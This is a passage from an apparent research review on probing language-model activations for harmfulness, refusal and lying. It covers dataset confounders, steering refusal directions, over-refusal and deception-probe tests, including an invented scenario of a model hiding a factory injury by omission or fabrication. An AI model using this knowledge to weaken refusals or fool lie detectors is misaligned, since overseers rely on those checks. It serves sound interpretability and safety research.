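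The swapped texts count as harmless, so an accuracy of 8 per cent means that the probe still called 92 per cent of them harmful. The caption of the results table contradicts this by describing the probes as keeping high accuracy on these texts, which would be true only if harmful were the right label. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o paraphrased the swapped texts, keeping the harmless meaning but rewording the instruction, and accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe this as the probes correctly recognising harmless text, which confirms that harmless is the right label.

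The follow-up covered AdvBench and HarmBench, with Alpaca, another set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless class. Converted into the share of texts that the probes called harmful, the results for those collections are:

| Text | Called harmful |
|---|---|
| Original harmful request | Nearly all |
| Same sentence with harmless words | 64 to 79 per cent |
| Harmless content in a new sentence | 0 to 17 per cent |

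Replacing the dangerous words changed the probes' classification of between a fifth and a little over a third of the texts. Rephrasing the sentence changed it for most of the rest. These probes therefore depended much more on phrasing than on the words that made the requests dangerous. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better, also scoring only 23 to 30 per cent on swapped texts.

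The design lacks a fourth case, harmful content in a new sentence, which would show how much the probes respond to content without the familiar phrasing. The paraphrases may also have changed the texts' general style. A language model wrote Alpaca's instructions too, so a rewrite by GPT-4o may bring a text closer in style to the harmless class.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether requests were safe. The models were right about 96.5 to 100 per cent of them, which the researchers took as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked only about requests from the original collections, where a model that judged requests by their alarming words would also have done well. The test therefore doesn't show that the models would have succeeded where the probes failed.

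### The sentence frame and the dangerous word

The frame of a request is the part that stays the same after the swap, such as "How to make a …". Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions in a polite question wants the same thing as someone who demands them in a curt order, so changing the frame doesn't change the harm. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in their frames because of how two groups of researchers happened to assemble their texts, so balancing the frames removes nothing that belongs to harmfulness.

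The same artefact can mislead a model as well as a probe. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to delete only the explicitly harmful words from harmful requests of the kind used in safety training. The models' activations on the remaining text were closer to their activations on harmless requests they wrongly refused than to those on harmless requests they answered.

The replaced word, by contrast, is a context-dependent feature of harmfulness, like "not" in contradictions. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" in "How to make a bomb" makes the request harmless, as the swap was meant to do, so "bomb" has a high probability of necessity (PN) in that sentence. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is well below 1, because a pupil may ask when the first atomic bomb fell. Wang and colleagues call such words superficial, but a probe must use them to pass their test. The original request and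 its swapped version differ only in that word, so a probe that didn't use it would classify both the same way.

A harmful request about a bomb stays harmful if the writer describes the device without naming it. Its harmfulness therefore depends on the reference to a bomb, not on the word "bomb". A researcher who rewrites harmful requests in milder terms with the same meaning balances only the wording between the two classes. If the researcher replaces the dangerous object with a harmless one, the request becomes harmless and belongs in the other class.

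Still, some of the vocabulary gap is an artefact. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that safety datasets contain more near-duplicates than equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also argues that the datasets overuse explicit alarming language, which real attackers avoid because it sets off safeguards. If so, "bomb" is too common in these datasets for the same reason that "not" is too common in contradictions written to order. Removing the whole gap would then remove a real part of the concept along with the excess.

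Wang and colleagues' direct evidence about alarming words comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process (stopping a program). The probes classified 40 to 80 per cent of these safe prompts as harmful. Words such as "kill" could explain this, but so could phrasing, because all XSTest prompts are short questions and the swap experiment showed that the probes respond strongly to phrasing. The probes also raised false alarms at least as often on texts with the dangerous words removed. A better test would compare each prompt with a version that uses an ordinary verb, such as "How do I restart a Python process?"

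The rate of 40 to 80 per cent on XSTest also depends heavily on the probe and its cut-off. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built difference-of-means probes from AdvBench and Alpaca in five models and set each cut-off to catch about 95 per cent of similar harmful requests. These probes flagged between 0 and 1.2 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) does show keyword errors elsewhere, with several probes flagging talk about game strategy as harmful.

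### What a good word counter proves

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words. Within a collection, these classified 84 to 100 per cent of texts correctly, usually more than 95. The researchers argued that the probes should have done much better if they detected harmfulness at a deeper level, so they are probably matching surface patterns too.

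That inference is weak. A perfect probe for harmfulness would score 100 per cent, and naive Bayes would still score about 95, because people who ask for harmful things have to name them. A probe that only counted words would produce almost the same two scores. The result is about equally likely whether the probe detects harmfulness or counts words, so it gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

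The texts that word counts misclassify are more informative. Suppose naive Bayes classifies 950 of 1,000 texts correctly and the probe 990. The probe makes only 10 mistakes, so it must be right on at least 40 of the 50 texts that naive Bayes gets wrong. It is using information that word counts lack, although that could be another shortcut, such as sentence length.

Schwarz collected many such difficult cases. He had language models write pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, and reviewed all 450 pairs by hand. On the main set of 70 pairs, the classifiers that he had trained on AdvBench and Alpaca gave these AUROC values:

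| Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | Broad test | Same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Activation probes in five models | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |

The word counter and the probes score almost equally on the broad test, but this comparison within a dataset hides a real difference between them. On the pairs, the word counter scores close to chance, while the probes score well above it.

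Word counts can still help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the pairs. A word counter that Schwarz trained on some of the pairs reached 0.955 on others. A request to spread a malicious program and a request to analyse one share a topic but name different actions, and a word counter can learn the names of the actions. Some of its success may instead come from patterns in how language models worded the pairs. In either case, a word counter can score highly even when the dataset is carefully built and the concept is sound.

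### What a vocabulary-balanced dataset contains

Dropping examples until alarming words are equally common in both classes discards most of the plainly harmful requests. Imagine 100 harmful requests, 80 of which contain an alarming word, and 100 harmless ones, 5 of which do. If the researcher keeps every harmless request, they can keep the 20 harmful requests without an alarming word but only 1 of the 80 that contain one. The direction is then computed from harmful requests that are almost all indirect or euphemistic. Keeping all the harmful requests instead would leave only about 6 harmless ones.

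Rewriting avoids the loss but changes what separates the classes. For most of XSTest's safe prompts, Röttger and colleagues wrote an unsafe contrast with as few edits as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". "Kill" appears on both sides and cancels in the difference of means, which leaves the difference between a process and a person. Each further round of balancing leaves the classes separated by whichever words now determine the label. If the researcher also balanced "person" by adding harmless questions about killing a person in a video game, the mention of a game would separate the classes.

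*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful content, pairs each type of harmful request with a harmless counterpart. The counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but takes one of nine legitimate angles, including history, statistics, law and etymology. The paper argues that this leaves intent as the only thing the classifier can use. But the harmless requests also contain the language of historians and statisticians, which a classifier could learn instead. A direction computed from these pairs would mainly contrast wanting to do something with wanting to know about it.

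*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) holds even more constant. Its 805 prompts form 115 sets, and within each set the underlying task stays the same while the stated purpose ranges from benign to malicious. A direction built from these prompts would track the stated purpose, so it might miss a dangerous request made without one.

These datasets suit a monitor that has to distinguish criminals from professionals who use the same vocabulary. On Schwarz's 70 pairs, his original probes caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of their harmless counterparts, mostly because the probes responded to the topic. Classifiers trained on activations from the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. Balancing the topic clearly helped on this task, but that doesn't show that the new direction is a better measure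 of harmfulness for blunt requests, where there was little need for a subtler probe.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found a less destructive way to balance vocabulary. They observed that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label, and some probes nearly reach their maximum score after 32 examples. For their own dataset, a language model rewrote each harmful request and wrote a harmless twin that shared as many words with it as possible. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the twin asks the same about stage money. When a word kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, later pairs used it in the other kind.

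The deciding words therefore still differ within each pair, and the labels remain correct, but no single word should predict the label across the dataset, as in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. This again reduces coverage. The printer request was originally a question about making counterfeit money, and the rewrite removed the word "counterfeit", which would have made the user's intent clear to any reader.

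### Varying harm and vocabulary separately

If researchers cross harm with vocabulary, they can measure the effect of each. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful requests with and without alarming words, as well as harmless requests with them. A Qwen model refused all the harmful requests in both versions, and a harm probe gave them nearly identical average scores, 0.983 with alarming words and 0.982 without. Both measures were close to their maximum, so they could have hidden an effect of the words. In a setting with fewer refusals, the rates were:

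| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 66 per cent |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 59 per cent |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 12 per cent |

Removing the words lowered refusal by 7 percentage points, while removing the harm and keeping the words lowered it by 54. This fits the distinction between spelling and meaning, because the more mildly worded requests still asked for harmful things. But the second comparison measures refusals, and a model can recognise harm without refusing.

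Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, isolated the words more strictly. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of alarming and neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added one word to the end of the prompt and subtracted the activation for the neutral version from the activation for the alarming one, which cancels the effects of the prompt and of adding a word. For 21 of the 24 alarming words, the average difference had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96 with a common direction.

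This direction may contain meaning as well as spelling, so projecting it out of a harmfulness direction could remove more than vocabulary. In another experiment, they took ten words with especially large shifts and added them to harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In 98.6 per cent of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so the word had apparently changed the request as the model interpreted it.

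Synonyms give cleaner evidence that vocabulary can be a nuisance variable. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that models wrongly refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by 2 points at most. The requests kept their meaning, so this part of the models' behaviour depended on wording alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend controlling vocabulary in safety evaluations. Their results support this well for the choice between synonyms, but not for words that change what is being requested, such as "bomb" and "garden".

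### Identity terms, slurs and swear words

Researchers who built detectors for toxic language met the same problem earlier. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, divided the words that set off such detectors into three groups and measured how strongly each went with the "toxic" label in a collection of 86,000 tweets:

| Words | Correlation with the label |
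|---|---|
| Neutral names for minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim" | 0.04 |
| Slurs and other possibly offensive names for minorities | 0.26 |
| Swear words | 0.67 |

The order of these correlations is a poor guide to what is part of toxicity. A slur is usually an attack, but members of the group may use it among themselves, so like "bomb" it is often necessary to the label but not sufficient. Its correlation is modest partly because only about 4 per cent of the training tweets contained a word from that category. Swear words are far more common and often express friendship or emphasis.

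Neutral identity terms do not make a statement toxic. They appear more often in toxic tweets at least partly because hateful people write about minorities, and not just because of how the tweets were collected. There is still good reason to balance these terms, since a detector that relies on them silences the people it should protect. But simply swapping words can go wrong, because, as Zhou and colleagues note, replacing a minority group with a majority group can drastically change what a sentence means.

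They also tested a training method that discourages a classifier from relying on chosen words. When they applied it to swear words, the false alarm rate on harmless tweets containing those words fell from 65 to 44 per cent, but overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2 to 89.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the classifier needed these words to perform well. Some of the loss in accuracy may not be real, because the test labels contained errors. For example, annotators had marked a tweet as toxic when its author had only used a mild swear word to complain of being annoying.

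Dialect needed a different remedy because the labels themselves were wrong. Annotators had too often labelled harmless tweets in African American English as toxic. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to translate toxic-labelled tweets into a variety of English associated with white Americans, and changed the label when a classifier judged the translation harmless. This changed 954 labels and lowered the false alarm rate on tweets in the dialect from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent, a larger reduction than any of the debiasing methods they tried achieved. They agreed with 84 per cent of the 50 changes they checked by hand, but warned against using the automatic translations in practice.

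## Is the phrasing of refusals part of refusal?

Researchers often compute refusal directions from the same texts as harmfulness directions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made models refuse harmless instructions, and their refusals of harmful ones depended on it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies the same method to 450 prompts from AdvBench and 450 from Alpaca, taking the activation at the last token before the reply.

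The two sets of prompts differ in harm, and the model refuses almost all of one set and almost none of the other. Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector w to the activation and a refusal adds a vector c. The four possible combinations then have these averages:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | b + w + c | b + w |
| Harmless request | b + c | b |

The usual method compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, which gives w + c. Comparing two cells in the same row would give c alone.

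In this contrast, harm is a confounder because it makes a refusal more likely and also changes the activations directly. It isn't part of refusal in the broad sense, because a model may also decline a harmless request, such as transcribing a recording it can't hear. The phrasing of refusals is harder to classify, and whether it is part of refusal depends on what a refusal is.

### An act, a decision or a phrase

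"Refusal" can mean the act of declining, which includes any reply that withholds what the user asked for. It can also mean a decision already present in the activations before the model writes a word, or a set of stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

Many studies use the phrases to measure the other two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows a common convention of listing typical refusal phrases and counting a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. This makes phrasing part of the label by definition. Any reply counts as a refusal once a listed phrase is added, and stops counting as one when every listed phrase is removed, so containing a listed phrase has a PN and a PS of 1.

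People don't identify refusals by matching phrases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected a model's replies to the 450 XSTest prompts, and three of the researchers labelled each one. All three agreed on 401 replies. Phrase matching gave the same label for 90.0 per cent of these, so it was wrong about roughly 40. WildGuard, a classifier trained for such judgements, matched the researchers on 96.3 per cent. The replies that the researchers disagreed on show that the act of declining has vague boundaries too. In one, the model was asked how to get rid of bed bugs, said that it couldn't give specific pest control advice, and then offered general information. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase matching less reliable for models that write out their reasoning.

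A model can also decline without a stock phrase. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided the refusals in safety training data into a stock statement and a rationale, which gives the reason. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rationales alone and asked it how to blow up a house. It replied that this was highly illegal and dangerous. Most readers would call that a refusal, but a phrase matcher could easily miss it. Training on the rationales alone also reduced refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful, so the stock statements had affected which requests the model refused as well as how it worded its refusals.

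The probability of necessity (PN) of a stock phrase for the act of declining varies between replies. If the phrase comes before a reason, the reply is usually still a refusal without it, but if the whole reply is "I can't help with that", removing the phrase leaves no reply.

### Harm and refusal at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template. The chat template here means the fixed markers that follow the instruction and prompt the model to begin its reply.

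At each position, they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at the two groups in which harm and refusal come apart. One contained harmful requests that the model answered. The other contained harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. For each activation h, they computed

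s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

A positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the instruction, the harmful requests the model answered had mostly positive scores and the harmless requests it refused had negative ones, so the activations clustered by harm. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed and the activations clustered by refusal. The reversal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2.

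Zhao and colleagues selected the answered harmful requests separately for each position. With the template, the models refused nearly all the requests in AdvBench, so the researchers also searched Sorry-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, for ones the models answered. For the end of the instruction, they looked for requests the models answered without the template, which were easier to find. Llama 3, for example, refused 96.0 per cent of harmful requests with the template and 58.9 per cent without it. Differences between the two selections may therefore explain part of the reversal.

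Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the average cosine between them was only about 0.1. This is weaker evidence that the two concepts are separate than it seems, because both directions came mainly from the same contrast between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Only the position differed, and a model may represent one concept along different directions at different positions. The gap also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in middle layers and furthest apart in late layers.

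### When "No" is a helpful answer

The reply-inversion test gives better evidence that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No". If a direction makes the model judge requests as more harmful, steering along it should change that answer to "Certainly".

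On Qwen2, steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Steering harmful requests against the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but steering them against the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly represents surface signals of refusal.

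When harmless requests were steered against the refusal direction, Qwen2 tended to answer "Certainly", though the requests had not become more harmful. "No" is not a refusal in this test, because the model is answering the question it was asked. If the direction represented only declining, steering against it should have had little effect on which answer the model gave. The refusal direction therefore seems to include a preference for negative over affirmative wording, which usually accompanies refusal.

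However, Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question. They applied the refusal direction to all the input tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect on the earlier tokens alone. Their harmfulness direction also captured a good deal about the topic of requests. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, steering against a harmfulness direction derived from the same category produced "No" in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for a direction derived from political campaigning requests.

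A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction changed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result did not reproduce in a stricter version of the test, which used steering vectors of equal length and compared them with random directions. There, the harm direction changed none of Llama's answers, though it pushed them slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues tested the older Llama 3, so this doesn't refute their result, but the evidence from Qwen models is now considerably stronger.

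### Eleven directions and their wording

Joad and colleagues asked whether refusals for different reasons share one direction. They built eleven directions, each from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or hate speech. Others assumed that the model was a person, required abilities it lacked, or left out necessary information. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

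In Gemma, the cosines between directions from different categories were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. The cosine was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, and −0.06 between those for incomplete requests and XSTest. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction, and a language model sorted the replies into five categories. Four were kinds of refusal, which cited safety or ethics, cited a lack of ability, called the request unclear, or gave no reason. The fifth was for replies that did not refuse. The most common category for each direction was:

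| Prompts behind the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | Ability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Need abilities it lacks | Ability (100%) | Unclear (40%) | Ability (84%) |
| Have no determinate answer | Ability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Ability (80%) |
| Leave out information | Unclear (76%) | Unclear (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Seven sets related to safety | Safety (56–100%) | Safety (68–92%) | Safety (96–100%) |

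When steered with the first direction, for example, Gemma answered a question about stealing money by saying that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. The reason a model gives for refusing therefore depends on the prompts used to find the direction, most clearly in Gemma.

Some of this could come from the topic of the prompts. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts behind several directions, keeping the subject but inviting another kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts did not have this effect, and three rewrites of other prompts to invite safety refusals raised those refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33. They conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites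 clearly supports this.

Despite their differences, the directions had much the same effect on whether a model refused. At full strength, each of the eleven made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts and at least 93 per cent of harmless ones. The main exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left refusals near their starting level of 50 per cent. At moderate strengths, the safety directions raised refusals faster than the others.

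Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to look for what the directions share. For each direction, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, most specific to refused prompts. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists, depending on the layer.

The shared part may be smaller than this suggests, because ten of the eleven directions used the same ordinary prompts for comparison. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal and for ordinary prompts are all the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Both refusal directions start from the ordinary corner, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore be expected even if the two kinds of refusal were no closer to each other than to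 ordinary prompts. The steering results are better evidence for a common component, though that component could represent declining or simply a departure from ordinary requests.

### Does refusal respond to harm or to wider moral content?

If harm is a confounder, a researcher needs to know what else leads a model to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends only on harm or also on other moral content, using pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The method copies part of the activation from one request into the model's processing of the other and measures how far this moves the model towards refusing. Copying can be limited to a few directions that separate moral from neutral stories, to measure what share of the full effect they reproduce.

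In OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the shares were:

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying the harm direction alone had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, so wider moral content added nothing. With 42 pairs, however, the 95 per cent interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

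In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, compared with 0.59 for harm alone. This suggests that its refusals depend on broader moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but with only 19 pairs, the result was inconclusive. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, refusal correlated mainly with harm, but this is not causal evidence.

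This study derived its refusal direction from requests that the model refused and requests that it answered, so the direction probably already encoded some harmfulness. This could make refusal look more dependent on harm than it is. But if the result for Llama is right, balancing harm will not remove all the confounding in that model, because the refused requests will still differ from the answered ones in other moral respects.

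### Holding harm fixed

Joad and colleagues compared refused with answered requests at each level of harm in Gemma. In the linear model, both comparisons should give the same vector c. They did not:

| Comparison | Cosine with the usual direction |
|---|---|
| Refused and answered harmful requests | 0.47 |
| Refused and answered harmless requests | 0.10 |

The cosine between the two harm-balanced directions was only about 0.28, lower than noise alone would explain. Directions from separate samples had cosines of 0.86 with each other for harmful requests and 0.77 for harmless ones. If the two harm-balanced directions estimated the same vector, their expected cosine would be about √(0.86 × 0.77) = 0.81.

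So at least in Gemma, no single direction represents refusal at equal harm. The activations for a mistaken refusal differ from those for a justified one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that harmless requests that a model refused overlapped with answered requests along the usual refusal direction. In contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw activations group by refusal at the end of the template. Differences in model, layer or measure may explain the conflict.

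Balancing harm by selection can also create a new difference between refused and answered requests. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain words such as "kill", so the refused harmless requests will have more alarming vocabulary than the answered ones. A researcher would need to balance that vocabulary too, or the refusal direction will partly encode it.

### Holding the opening phrase fixed

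If refusal means using one of a list of stock phrases, nobody can balance those phrases across the two classes, because every text in one class contains at least one of them and no text in the other does.

If refusal means the act of declining, researchers can find texts that separate it from its usual phrasing. The reply about the bed bugs contains "I can't" and still helps, while the reply from Kim and Kim's model declines without a stock phrase. But if all the refused requests are harmful and all the answered ones are harmless, balancing the phrasing leaves the difference in harm intact. The researcher has then removed something close to refusal and kept the confounder, so harm makes up a larger share of the direction than before.

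If the direction is meant to capture a decision the model makes before it replies, the refusal's opening phrase is a consequence of the activation being measured. Balancing the dataset on that phrase means selecting requests by what the model later wrote, which removes the refusals that begin in the usual way. The remaining refusals may be hesitant or unusual.

Holding both harm and the opening fixed removes the confounder, but it leaves the same unusual refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports the one direct measurement. The remaining direction was almost at right angles to harm (cosine 0.06) and separated refusals from answers only weakly (AUROC 0.648 on 70 requests). This could be because little of refusal is left once both are fixed, or because the sample was too small to find it.

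The three definitions lead to different results:

| Meaning of "refusal" | Harm fixed | Opening fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | Those phrases | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |
| Decision before the reply | The decision | Harm and an unusual set of decisions | An unusual set of decisions |
| Act of declining | Declining in its usual wording | Declining mixed with harm | Declining apart from its usual opening |

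If refusal means the decision not to help, the direction most worth calling refusal comes from a dataset that holds harm fixed and lets the wording vary. If it means the act of declining, holding both fixed is defensible as long as the dataset contains enough refusals without stock phrases and enough helpful replies with them. The researcher should balance only the particular opening phrase and keep anything else in the reply that tells the user the model won't help. The refusals should also give several kinds of reason, since a dataset whose refusals always mention safety will produce a direction for safety refusals.

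## Which features of lies belong to lying?

A reader can usually recognise a refusal from the reply alone, but not a lie. Suppose a shop is closed on Mondays. Someone who knows this and tells a friend that the shop is open on Mondays is lying, while someone who says the same words after misreading the sign is mistaken. The two speakers differ in what they believe, which no measurement of the text can show.

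No particular word, phrase or length defines a lie, unlike a sonnet, which is defined partly by its fourteen lines. Most features that distinguish lies from true answers are effects of lying or artefacts of how the data was collected. Belief and intention are harder to classify, because researchers have to decide what they mean for a language model.

### What lying and deception require

To lie is to assert something one believes is false. An actor who announces that he is the King of Denmark isn't lying, and neither is a friend who calls a downpour "lovely weather", because neither presents the literal words as true.

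Deception requires an intention to mislead. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the evidence for human-like misbehaviour in AI, define strategic deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve something other than the truth. A car dealer who answers a question about the brakes by praising the new tyres may deceive the buyer without saying anything she believes false. Conversely, a pupil may deny breaking a window although he knows that everyone has seen the video. He is lying with no hope of misleading anyone. Some philosophers would not call this a lie, because they require an intention to mislead for lying too. Without that extra condition, the requirements are:

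| | Lying | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion | Required | Not required |
| The speaker believes the assertion is false | Required | Not required |
| An intention to mislead | Not required | Required |

Neither definition requires the statement to be false. If the shop has started opening on Mondays and the liar doesn't know, his statement is true but still a lie.

### The length of lies

The four-cell example assumed that 80 per cent of lies were short, compared with 40 per cent of true answers. If lengths follow a normal distribution, that is a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. *Cues to Deception* (2003), by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, pooled studies of people and found that lies were only 0.03 standard deviations shorter than true accounts, though they were 0.30 standard deviations less detailed. At those sizes, a random true account would be longer than a random lie about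 51 per cent of the time and more detailed about 58 per cent of the time.

Valerie Hauch and colleagues (2015) pooled 44 studies in which software counted the verbal cues, and also found small effects overall. Even these figures may be too high. Timothy Luke argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that publication bias and small samples may have greatly inflated many published cues, so the literature can't show which of them are real. A researcher who finds a large length gap between lies and true answers should therefore suspect how the dataset was built before attributing the gap to lying.

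The length of lies written by language models depends heavily on how researchers obtain them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the models had to keep both lies and truthful answers to one short sentence, which leaves little room for a difference in length. DolusChat is a collection of about 65,000 paired truthful and deceptive answers, which *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes as short and terse compared with what the models write themselves. Combining lies from DolusChat with true answers from a model's ordinary output would therefore create a length gap that had nothing to do with lying.

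The words of an answer can also be almost no help in telling whether it is a lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 models factual questions and told them to answer either honestly or falsely. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, close to guessing, while probes on the activations reached at least 0.998. This shows that lies about simple facts need not have a recognisable vocabulary, though it doesn't measure length directly.

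### Omission and fabrication

Length looks more essential when someone deceives by leaving something out. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, separates omission, which withholds relevant true information, from fabrication, which produces false content. In one of the study's scenarios, a model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard on a press led to a worker's injury. Reporting this will bring heavy fines, and a user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Here are some invented answers:

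| | Seven words | Thirteen words |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes, a guard failure injured one worker. | Yes, a guard failure allowed an unguarded press stroke that injured one worker. |
| Omission | One worker was injured on the press. | One worker was injured on the press, and a supervisor called for help. |
| Fabrication | No, the worker slipped and fell over. | No, the guard worked properly and the worker slipped on a wet floor. |

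Each kind of answer can be short or long, so length isn't part of omission or fabrication. An omission must leave out a particular fact. Leaving out the guard often makes an answer shorter, so length is an effect of omission, but lengthening the answer by mentioning the supervisor doesn't make it honest.

If a researcher balances honest answers and omissions so that both disclose the same relevant facts, nothing distinguishes them. Matching on "detail" or "informativeness" nearly does this. Matching on length can also erase the difference if the researcher shortens the honest answers, since cutting the words "a guard failure" turns an honest answer into an omission. Balancing disclosure is less of a problem for fabrication, because a fabricated answer can be as detailed as a true one.

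The omissions in the table contain nothing false, so they are deceptive but aren't lies. A direction for lying should therefore come from fabrications, while a direction for deception needs both fabrications and omissions.

A labeller can also mistake brevity for omission. Luikham used a small version of GPT-4.1 to judge the answers and checked it against a human rater on 120 of them. The judge and the rater agreed on omission 82 per cent of the time and on fabrication 85 per cent. In some of the disagreements, the judge had marked an answer as an omission only because it lacked some detail, although it contained everything the user needed. Such errors put short honest answers in the deceptive class, and the resulting length gap is an artefact of the labelling.

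The best training examples for a lie probe may depend on the kind of lie it has to detect. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes with added examples of fabrication, omission or exaggeration and tested them on four other sets of lies. At the shallower of two layers, adding exaggeration worked best for lies about the model's own identity, fabrication for wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics, and omission for false denials of hazardous knowledge. For lies about a user's secret, the best probe had none of the added examples. A mixture of all three kinds was never best. The researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact order may not hold, but the results don't support pooling every kind of deception by default.

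### Lying on instruction

Most datasets of model-written lies begin with an instruction to lie. That instruction makes a false answer more likely and also changes the activations directly, so it is a confounder. Kumar's data show that this confounder can account for nearly all of a probe's performance. The models often gave the correct answer despite the instruction, so between 29 and 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples may not have contained a lie. If the probes detected lies, they should have done worse on these examples, but in the largest model the AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had answered correctly.

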